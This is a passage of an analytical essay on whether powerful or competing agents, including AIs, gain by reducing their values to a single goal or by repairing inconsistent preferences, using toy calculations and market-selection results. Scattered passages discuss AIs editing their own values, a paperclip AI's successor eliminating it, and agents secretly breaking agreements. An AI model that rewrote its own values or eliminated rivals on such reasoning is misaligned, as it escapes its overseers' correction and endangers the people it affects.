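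But an agent that wants everything can want it for more than one purpose. And if a rich agent has other uses for its resources, its desire for certainty need only take a small share of them. Suppose each of the three satiable values is worth 10 if it survives, and every 10 units spent protecting one cuts the chance of losing it by a factor of ten. An agent that weighs this protection against music will spend about 59 units protecting the three values if it has 100 units, but only about 131 if it has 10,000.

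The LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will …* objects that a utility maximizer need not want all the resources it can get, because its utility function can depend on more than what it owns. For instance, an agent could care about leaving other people's land alone, and then taking the land would make things worse by its own standards.

A tiny share of an agent's resources can be enough to satisfy a value, but only if the agent still holds that value. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy, which is like $77 to a man with $170 billion. Yudkowsky expects it to refuse, as the man would if asked for the $77. So if an agent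 that cares about life on Earth deleted that value, it might give up the whole planet to gain less than a billionth more energy.

### When more is always worth more

If an agent's values are linear in resources, it has more reason to worry about losing a share of its resources to inconsistency as it grows richer. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that our descendants could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear in resources, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, and a 5% loss would waste a billion galaxies. An agent with linear values should therefore be willing to devote enormous resources to reducing that loss.

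Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. An agent with linear values should then put almost everything into whatever gives the most value per unit, but it still has good reason to keep its other values. An advanced civilization could use a galaxy in an astronomical number of ways, and an agent that deleted its other values early would settle on one use before exploring many of them.

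Even an agent whose values have diminishing returns can behave as if they were linear, if it cares about the total amount of something in the world. Suppose other people already supply a million units of each of the four values, and the agent adds its 10,000. Its last unit of music is then worth almost as much as its first, because both are small additions to a large total. A leak of only 0.4% is enough to make a single goal better than staying as it is, provided the agent doesn't go on to damage what others supply. (A complete repair is still slightly better than either.)

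In this case, growing richer strengthens the argument for keeping several values. With 100 million units, the agent would have a hundred times what others supply of each value, and the break-even leak would return to 91%. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, everything humanity could do would add little to the total. For an agent that cares about the whole universe, even values that eventually level off may therefore be roughly linear over the range it can affect.

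An agent that cares only about the difference it makes avoids this problem, but it may be very sensitive to what its inconsistency produces. Suppose it thinks the value of good things has a maximum, and the disvalue of bad things has a maximum of the same size. One star system full of good lives gets it halfway to the first, and one full of terrible lives gets it halfway to the second. If it settles 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something terrible, it gets nearly all the possible value from the good, but the bad adds up to a full star system and cancels half of that value. This agent can ignore an inconsistency that merely wastes 5% of its resources, but one that sometimes leads it to create things it considers terrible is a serious matter even if it uses only a minute share of them.

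The agent could instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what remains. One terrible star system would then hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this approach implausible too, because if a million galaxies of bad lives exactly cancelled some larger number of galaxies of good ones, one more happy star system would lift the future from no better than extinction to close to the best possible.

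### Does intelligence remove inconsistency?

So far the leak rate has stayed at 5%, but more powerful agents are usually more intelligent, and intelligence could change that rate. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must roughly hold before an agent will reform itself without outside help. The agent must detect the inconsistency, face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make the problem a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.

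Intelligence clearly helps an agent detect its contradictions. It also helps the agent work out how much they harm it, which is why Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove their weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares broadly agree. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that AI systems understand their own internal workings no better than people understand their neurons, but that this will eventually change. A system that can rework itself will then fix whatever it regards as a flaw.

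Greater intelligence can lead an agent to discard values as well as mistakes, because what counts as a flaw depends on what the agent already wants. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may just become more dangerous. If two of an AI's drives conflict, its other drives will determine how it settles the conflict, and the result may look strange to us. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that starts with something like human curiosity. On reflection, it might replace this with a more efficient calculation of how useful new information would be. The AI would approve of the change, but it would no longer want to learn anything for its own sake.

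By contrast, Thorstad suggests in *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that more complex thinking brings more ways to be inconsistent. An agent that notices more differences between situations can have preferences about more of them, and every new preference has to fit with the rest. Someone may turn down $1 from a stranger who is keeping $9, but pick up a dollar lying in the street. An animal that responds only to the size of the reward would take both. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which allows conflicts that a simpler creature can't have. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes.

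Some of these conflicts disappear once we describe the options fully, since a dollar that comes with an insult is a different outcome from a dollar found in the street. But the number of possible conflicts grows quickly as an agent distinguishes more options. There are 120 sets of three in which a cycle could occur with 10 options, and 161,700 with 100. Even if the cycle rate falls from 5% to 0.1% over that range, the number of cycles rises from 6 to about 160.

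Both sides could therefore be right, since one mainly describes how well an agent corrects its contradictions and the other how many it can have. The leak rate also depends on what is at stake in each contradiction. An intelligent agent that fixes its most harmful mistakes first could end up with more contradictions than a simple agent but lose less to them. The measurements on language models fit this account, since more capable models show fewer plain cycles but improve less reliably on stricter tests.

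Intelligence also doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. An agent can become much better at chemistry or software without learning anything about how its own preferences fit together. It would then have more power to act on contradictions in those preferences that it hasn't yet found.

### Fewer adversaries, stranger options

A dominant agent has less to fear from money pumps. Suppose an agent with 100 units has a 10% chance of meeting an adversary who takes one unit in each of three rounds. Its expected loss is 0.3 units, or 0.3% of its resources. With 10,000 units, it might lose 100 units in each of the three rounds. But if the chance that anyone can outwit it is now only 0.1%, its expected loss is still 0.3 units, or 0.003% of its resources.

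However, a dominant agent can still waste resources without an adversary's involvement. A city that pays both to attract cars and to keep them away still wastes money after it becomes the richest in the country. Losing to others can also be a useful warning, as it was for most people in the experiments on preference reversals. An agent that nobody can exploit doesn't get this warning, so it may keep undoing its own work for much longer.

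Power also gives an agent options on which its values disagree more sharply. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of three theories of what makes a life go well. On the first, it is the quality of a person's experiences, on the second, getting what they want, and on the third, having a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today, these theories mostly support the same actions, because money, education and health improve people's lives on all three. But a very advanced civilization could create beings that live in constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing, or beings whose every preference is satisfied but who feel little pleasure.

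An agent can lose far more to the same inconsistency as it gains power. Suppose it judges lives by happiness on some days and by achievement on others. While it is poor, this hardly matters, since it will pay for a school by either standard. Once it is powerful, it might build a world of blissful machines, tear it down to build one of striving artists, and then change its mind again.

A more powerful agent would also lose more by settling on a single theory. Suppose the blissful world scores 100 for happiness and 0 for achievement, and the artists' world scores 20 for happiness and 100 for achievement. An agent that had dropped its concern for achievement would choose the blissful world and get no achievement. If it gave half its resources to each world, it could have 60 for happiness and 50 for achievement. Greater power may increase the leak rate, but it also gives the agent a strong reason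 to repair the inconsistency by finding a compromise.

### Editing oneself

People can't easily change what they value. A shopper who notices a contradiction may need months to break the habit behind it, and nobody can stop loving music by deciding to. An agent that could easily edit its own preferences would meet the last of AI Impacts' four conditions. It could fix inconsistencies that are too much trouble for a person to fix, so it would become more coherent.

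Easier editing helps consolidation much less than it helps repair. Most of the burden of repair is the work of finding and correcting contradictions, which easier editing reduces. Consolidation also takes less work, but its main drawback is the loss of the other values, which stays the same however easy the edit is.

An edit also has to do what the agent intended. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI has reason to fear a more capable version of itself, just as people have reason to fear a more capable AI, because the new AI may not share their goals. In one of his examples, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI and gives it an exact copy of its goal. But under that goal, each AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself. The new AI is therefore a competitor, and would do better by eliminating the old one.

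Salib expects an AI's behavior to depend on which of three abilities it acquires first. If it can improve itself before it understands the danger of doing so, it may go ahead carelessly. If it understands the danger but can't yet control the goals of the improved version, it has good reason to wait. Once it can control those goals, it can improve itself safely. His argument applies directly to repair, which changes the agent's preferences on purpose, and less to changes that leave its goals alone, such as running the same program on a faster computer.

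As the agent in the logarithmic example becomes richer, it should be more careful about editing itself. Suppose a repair would stop the 5% leak but might accidentally delete one of the four values. With 100 units, a successful repair gains about 0.2, and an accident leaves the agent about 2.4 worse off than a success would, so the repair is worth trying if the chance of an accident is below about 8%. With 10,000 units, the gain is still about 0.2, but an accident leaves the agent about 7 worse off, so the chance must be below 3%.

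An agent could reduce the risk of accidentally losing a value by testing each change on a copy before adopting it. Checking that a copy still wants one simple thing is easier than checking that it has kept four values and the right balance between them. An agent that worries about accidents might therefore find a single goal attractive, but by adopting one it would certainly lose three values to avoid a small chance of losing one.

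There is a little evidence about which changes current AI systems would favor. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes an experiment in which five language models each took on an identity and rated others they could switch to. Across 29,400 ratings, every coherent identity scored higher on average than its incoherent counterpart, even though no model saw both versions in the same trial. This suggests some preference for consistency, but the models only gave ratings, and a coherent identity can still include many values.

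Easy self-modification is most dangerous for an agent whose priorities change with its circumstances. Someone who is furious with a friend at midnight can't delete their affection for that friend, and by morning they are usually glad they couldn't. An agent that could rewrite itself in a second might do so while one of its values temporarily outweighed the others. Yudkowsky and Soares compare self-modification to drug addiction, in which each step can make a person less willing or able to turn back.

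An agent could guard against this by delaying any edit to its values, and making the edit only if it still wanted it at several different times. If it kept a backup of its old values, it would need to leave the backup with someone else who had the power to use it, such as an unedited copy of itself. An agent that has come to care only about music has no reason to restore its old values.

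## How do competitors and a long time horizon change the comparison?

An agent can take as long as it likes over a change to its values if it has no rivals. Rivals may shorten that time, because even small losses from inconsistency can add up until a competitor outgrows the agent. Competition among traders can protect an inconsistent consumer, as it protected Naif, but it doesn't protect an agent from rivals that want to replace it.

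### How leaks compound

Suppose two agents start with the same resources and grow equally fast, except that one of them loses a share L of its resources to inconsistency in every period. After t periods, the leaking agent's size as a share of its rival's is

(1 − L)ᵗ

| Leak rate per period | Periods until the agent is half its rival's size | Periods until it is a tenth of its rival's size |
|---|---|---|
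| 0.2% | 346 | 1,150 |
| 1% | 69 | 229 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |

Repeated losses compound like this only if the agent would have reinvested what it lost. Imagine a family business with $1 million of capital that earns $100,000 a year. The family lives on $60,000 and reinvests $40,000. If it wastes $10,000 a year through inconsistent decisions and covers the loss by living on less, the business still grows by 4% a year and keeps up with its competitors. If the family reinvests less instead, the business grows by 3% a year, and after about 72 years it will be half the size of an otherwise identical competitor.

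Other differences between rivals can easily outweigh a leak. An agent that would grow by 6% a period but leaks 1% still grows by about 4.9%, so it pulls ahead of a perfectly coherent rival that grows by 4%. Tolerating some inconsistency might even be why it grows faster, if this saves it a lot of time and thought. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms in 1950, comparing competition to a race won by "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

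### When relative size matters

Being half the size of a rival doesn't hurt an agent that can keep what it has. Suppose the agent with 100 units and four logarithmic values grows by 5% each period and then loses 1% to the leak. After 69 periods it has about 1,450 units, while a rival without a leak has 2,900. Judged by the agent's four values, its budget has risen in worth from about 13 to 23.6. If it had stopped the leak by making music its single goal, it would have 2,900 units, but they would be worth only 8.0.

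In a war, by contrast, relative size can largely determine who wins. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size. An agent half as large as its rival then has a 20% chance of winning, and one a tenth as large has about a 1% chance. In a winner-take-all market, even a tiny gap may decide the outcome. If every customer uses the best search engine, the second-best gets none, even if it is only 1% worse.

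The outcome also depends on whether attacking or defending is easier. If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources, an agent that loses 1% of its resources each period will be safe from an equally fast-growing rival for about 109 periods, and one that loses 0.2% will be safe for about 549. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Carlsmith considers wars between civilizations spreading through space, and is surprised by how sure some people are that defenders would have the advantage. A commenter on the talk put the chance that they would at about 80%.

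### Does selection remove agents with several values?

One reply to DragonGod's refusal of the pill was that competition might produce expected utility maximizers anyway. Agents with several values will disappear if they keep losing to agents with one, even if none of them wants to change, just as a firm can go bankrupt against its owners' wishes.

Grace describes three ways the advantages of coherence could affect real agents. An agent may reform itself, its makers may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones, and only the first depends on what the agent wants.

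The makers of an agent want its choices to be consistent with their own values. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and then your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it may value red balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI could have done better together, so you have a reason to change it. This pressure favors a single goal only if the makers have one. A hospital that wants a system to save lives, respect patients and stay within budget would be alarmed if the system dropped two of those goals.

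Waste hurts an agent more directly when it has competitors. Grace imagines a company that rotates among three chief executives with different views of everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. A rival that kept any one of the three would waste less, and so would a rival whose executives agreed on a compromise and stuck to it. In this case, competition favors repairing the inconsistency as well as consolidating on a single goal.

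Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace points out that they haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that engineers sometimes achieve quickly what took evolution ages. Humans may also have faced pressure toward incoherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that human values themselves came from competition for limited resources. If he is right, competition has already produced at least one successful species whose members care about many things. However, *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that wealth, health and peace have made people unusually able to indulge moral preferences inherited from their foraging ancestors. Tougher competition might therefore remove some human values.

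### What markets select for

Economists have worked out in detail which agents competition removes, at least in simplified markets. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection among firms helps justify assuming that they maximize profits, because firms that don't will fail. Economists call this idea the market selection hypothesis.

Dutta and Radner (1999) showed that a firm whose single goal is to maximize expected profit does not give itself the best chance of survival. Blume and Easley explain that such a firm pays its owners whatever it holds above some limit, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Suppose a firm keeps $5 million in reserve, loses $1 million in one year out of three, and refills the reserve in every good year. Five bad years in a row will bankrupt it, which happens after 363 years on average. A firm that kept building up its reserve would pay its owners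 less but have a better chance of lasting.

An investor who cares only about money can fail much faster. Suppose the investor can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To maximize expected wealth, the investor would have to bet everything on heads every time. After ten tosses, expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but there is a 99.4% chance that the investor has lost everything. Wealth grows fastest in the long run under the Kelly rule, which here means betting 20% of current wealth on each toss, for typical growth of about 2% per toss. Someone who bets 20% on half the tosses and 10% on the others, for no reason, is inconsistent, but their wealth still typically grows by about 1.8% per toss.

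In a real market the odds aren't fixed, because prices depend on what everyone buys. Blume and Easley (1992) proved that selection still favors the investment rule that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. If only one trader uses that rule, that trader eventually owns all the wealth. Other rational traders can lose their money to people whose rules no rational trader would follow, because the rule that best suits a trader's preferences may not produce the fastest growth.

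Later theorems assume that all traders maximize expected utility and establish which of them survive, meaning that their consumption doesn't shrink to nothing. Sandroni (2000) proved that if traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those who do survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies. Both results require complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits.

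For the simplest case, in which the same probabilities apply in every period, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ pₛ ln(pₛ / qₛ)

Here β is the trader's patience, the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with this one. The true probability of state s is pₛ, and the trader believes it is qₛ. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get further from the truth. Every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. The formula does not include how much the trader enjoys consumption or dislikes risk.

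Traders with wrong beliefs end up with nothing because they willingly sell the goods they will need. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but Ben is sure that the figure is 60%. He thinks it practically impossible that it will rain on only half of the next million days, so he sells his claims to goods that would be delivered if that happened, and buys claims that pay only if it rains on 60% of them. It then rains on half the days, so the claims he bought pay nothing and he has no goods left.

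The table compares Ben with three other traders. All have logarithmic utility, so each saves a share β of their wealth and divides it between bets on rain and bets on dry weather in proportion to their beliefs. Cleo switches at random between two beliefs, so her index uses the average of the two beliefs' errors.

| Trader | Believed chance of rain (true chance 50%) | Share saved each period | Survival index | Periods until wealth halves relative to Cleo's |
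|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 95% | −0.051 | 27 |
| Ben | 60% | 98% | −0.041 | 45 |
| Cleo | 45% or 55%, at random | 98% | −0.025 | – |
| Dev | 70% | 98% | −0.107 | 8 |

Cleo is the only one of the four with incoherent beliefs, and she ends up with all the wealth. Dev's beliefs are coherent but far from the truth. Ana's are exactly right, but she spends too much too soon. Cleo would still gain from making her beliefs coherent, because settling on 50% would raise her index to −0.020. Changing what she spends her wealth on would not affect the index. Norman shows that under similar conditions, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, the equation biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the mix of types in a population.

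The traders in these theorems all consume a single good, so the theorems don't model different goals directly. But the results don't depend on what the good is for, so an agent that divides its spending among friends, music, learning and wild places should survive as well as an equally patient and accurate agent that spends everything on music.

An agent's goals can still affect its survival by determining when it has to spend. Someone who cares most about tonight's concert will save little, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible at the end of time can save almost everything. A market like this one therefore puts agents whose goals need resources early at a disadvantage, whether they have one such goal or ten.

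Selection also favors some kinds of simplicity, but in beliefs. Blume and Easley found that among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose hypotheses include the truth, selection favors those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they learn faster.

### When the wrong traders win

Selection can favor inaccurate beliefs when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, optimists push up the price of an asset so far that rational traders choose to consume more now. This is the best choice by their own preferences, but they save so little that they eventually vanish from the market.

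Misjudging risk can help too. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models traders who misjudge how much returns vary. They take too much risk and consume more than rational investors, yet it can become almost certain that they will end up with most of the wealth. The model assumes that their trades don't affect prices. In a real market, their mistakes would change prices as they grew richer, giving rational traders a chance to profit.

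*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models a market in which traders affect prices. One trader knows the economy's average growth rate, and the other always overestimates or underestimates it. Both consume only at the end and are more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. If the inaccurate trader is a pessimist or an extreme optimist, their share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. If they are a moderate optimist, they survive and the accurate trader's share shrinks towards zero instead. This happens because cautious traders hold too little stock for their wealth to grow as fast as possible, and optimism partly offsets their caution. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, the economy grows by 12% a period, and a trader who expects growth of anywhere from just over 12% to about 38% will outlast the accurate trader.

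Kogan and colleagues also found that a trader can influence prices after losing nearly all their wealth. In their simplest example, a trader with a negligible share of the wealth cuts the price of a stock in half by buying most of the goods available in the very worst outcomes, when goods are scarce and everyone else badly wants them. A small agent can therefore have a large effect if it concentrates its resources on the outcomes where goods are scarce.

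Even where selection favors accurate beliefs, it may take a very long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) describes a model with realistic numbers in which selection is "excessively slow." Survival in that model also depends on an investor's risk aversion, and slight differences in preferences can let an investor who is persistently wrong dominate the market.

Most of these theorems assume that every trader is coherent, so we can learn little about coherence itself from them. They do give an agent with several values a reason to become more patient and accurate, and sometimes to take more risk, but it can do all of this while keeping its values.

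### Copying a rival's strategy

An agent with several values can often compete by doing what its rivals do. Carlsmith discusses the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any strategy that works for others. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what it eventually does with them.

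The agent can also delegate the competing. Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, an agent that cares about friends and wild places could build a specialist that only earns money, and the agent could spend that money on everything it values. The agent would then get much of the efficiency of a single goal without consolidating its own values, provided the specialist hands over the money.

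Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may fail in important ways. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer wouldn't want to copy that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. The advantage might still be modest. In open space, an agent that spreads 1% faster reaches about 3% more volume in the same time, but it could gain much more if whoever arrives first keeps everything.

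An agent can also be at a disadvantage because it refuses to lie or steal, has fragile people to protect, or spends resources on ensuring that its successors share its values. A less reflective rival may win by using methods that it would reject on reflection. But competitors can't always be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so an agent that loses in one environment may do well in another.

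Agents that want different things can agree to avoid a race that would hurt them all, such as an arms race. They can't make such a deal with locusts, which want the race for its own sake. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require limits on locusts, though he warns that the power to enforce those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

Competition can also give an agent a reason to change its goals to bargain better. Omohundro noted in *The Basic AI Drives* that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, because rivals who could verify the change would be less likely to attack.

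Competition can also lead agents with a single goal to bargain their way into having more values. Suppose one agent cares only about music and another only about chess. Each has 100 units and a 20% chance of surviving an attack by a stronger rival. Together they would have a 60% chance, but neither trusts the other to share afterward. If each rewrites itself to care equally about music and chess, and can prove it, they can pool their 200 units and spend 100 on music and 100 on chess. By the music agent's original values, 100 units spent on music are worth 4.6, so the deal raises its expected value from 0.9 (0.2 × 4.6) to 2.8 (0.6 × 4.6).

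The same pressure could go much further. If agents always choose the most loyal ally available, each of them gains by giving loyalty slightly more weight than the others do. Agents that are barely surviving might keep increasing that weight until almost nothing remained of their original goals. They could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it in secret.

### How likely must elimination be?

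If rivals may eliminate the agent, it has to weigh the worth of its values against its chance of being around to pursue them. Take the agent with 100 units, four logarithmic values and a 5% leak. Suppose that elimination is worth zero, that a rival will eliminate the agent with probability p if it stays as it is, and that it will survive for certain if it adopts music as its single goal. Staying is worth (1 − p) × 12.8 and consolidating is worth 4.6, so consolidation is better only if

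p > 1 − 4.6 / 12.8 ≈ 64%

The threshold depends on how the agent's values respond to resources:

| Worth of r units spent on one value | Budget | Stay, if it survives | Single goal | Chance of elimination above which a single goal is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + r) | 100 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| ln(1 + r) | 10,000 | 31.1 | 9.2 | 70% |
| √r | 100 | 19.5 | 10 | 49% |
| r up to 20 units, then nothing more | 100 | 80 | 20 | 75% |
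| r | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0% |

A single goal doesn't guarantee survival, either. An agent that wants only music can still lose a war or make a bad investment, and rivals may band together against anyone who seems to be taking over. If the single-goal agent has a 20% chance of elimination, the 64% threshold rises to 71%.

The threshold also depends on what happens after the agent is eliminated. If the winner would destroy the wild places and leave a world the agent values at, say, −5, which is worse than nothing, the threshold drops to 46%. If the winner would preserve some of what the agent cares about, and the agent values that outcome at 3, the threshold rises to 84%.

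The agent should also check whether repair would protect it. Suppose it has an 80% chance of elimination if it stays as it is and a 50% chance if it repairs itself. Staying as it is has a value of 2.6, adopting a single goal 4.6, and repair 6.5, so repair is best even though the 80% danger is well above the 64% threshold. If inconsistency is the agent's only disadvantage, repair removes most of the danger. A single goal helps more than repair only if the agent's other values are a handicap, for instance if they commit it to defending a forest that its rivals are willing to burn.

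In that case, music may also be a handicap, since concerts use resources that a rival could put into weapons. The single goal that gives an agent the best chance of surviving may be survival or growth. An agent that wanted only to grow might be worth nothing by the values it started with. If so, no risk of elimination, however high, would justify the change.

### A longer horizon and the value of waiting

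A longer horizon gives a leak more time to do harm, but a single-goal agent also goes without its other values for longer. If the agent has a fresh budget of 100 units in each period, the outcome over 100 periods is worth about 1,280 if it stays as it is and about 460 if it adopts a single goal. Over 1,000 periods, both figures are ten times as large, so the agent still does better by staying as it is.

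The horizon matters more if leaks reduce later budgets. Suppose the agent's budget would grow by 5% a period without a leak. With a 1% leak, a single goal never catches up, because the agent's four values all gain from its growth. With a 5% leak, the agent's budget slowly shrinks while the single-goal agent's grows, and the single-goal agent gets more value per period from about the 145th period onward. A single goal eventually overtakes if the leak is above about 3.6%, far below the 91% that an agent with a fresh budget each period could tolerate. An agent with a very long future should therefore take even a moderate compounding leak seriously, though with a 5% leak it has well over a hundred periods to make the repair.

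A constant risk of elimination also matters more over a long horizon. Suppose the agent has a fresh budget each period and gets 12.8 from it until a rival eliminates the agent. If it adopted a single goal, it would get 4.6 every period with no risk of elimination. Over 100 periods, the agent does better by not adopting a single goal if its risk of elimination is below about 2.5% a period. Over 1,000 periods, the risk has to be below about 0.26% a period.

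These calculations leave out the option of waiting. An agent that stays as it is can usually adopt a single goal later, but after doing so it has no reason to bring its old values back. Waiting is therefore worth something whenever the agent expects to learn more about the danger.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival is coming that will eliminate the agent unless it adopts a single goal. Adopting one now is worth 4.6. Staying as it is whatever happens is worth 0.3 × 12.8, or about 3.9. If the agent will find out in time whether the rival is coming, it can wait and adopt a single goal only if it has to:

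0.3 × 12.8 + 0.7 × 4.6 ≈ 7.1

Waiting is much better than consolidating now, even though the chance of elimination is above the 64% threshold. It is better even with an unreliable warning, as long as the agent has more than about a 24% chance of learning of an approaching rival in time.

Waiting can be risky if relative size matters. An agent that loses 1% a period falls almost 10% behind an otherwise equal rival in ten periods, and in a winner-take-all market that gap could decide the outcome before any warning comes. While it waits, the agent can reduce this risk by making the most valuable repairs and saving more. It can also concentrate on competing for a while, like the student who thinks only about exams for a month.
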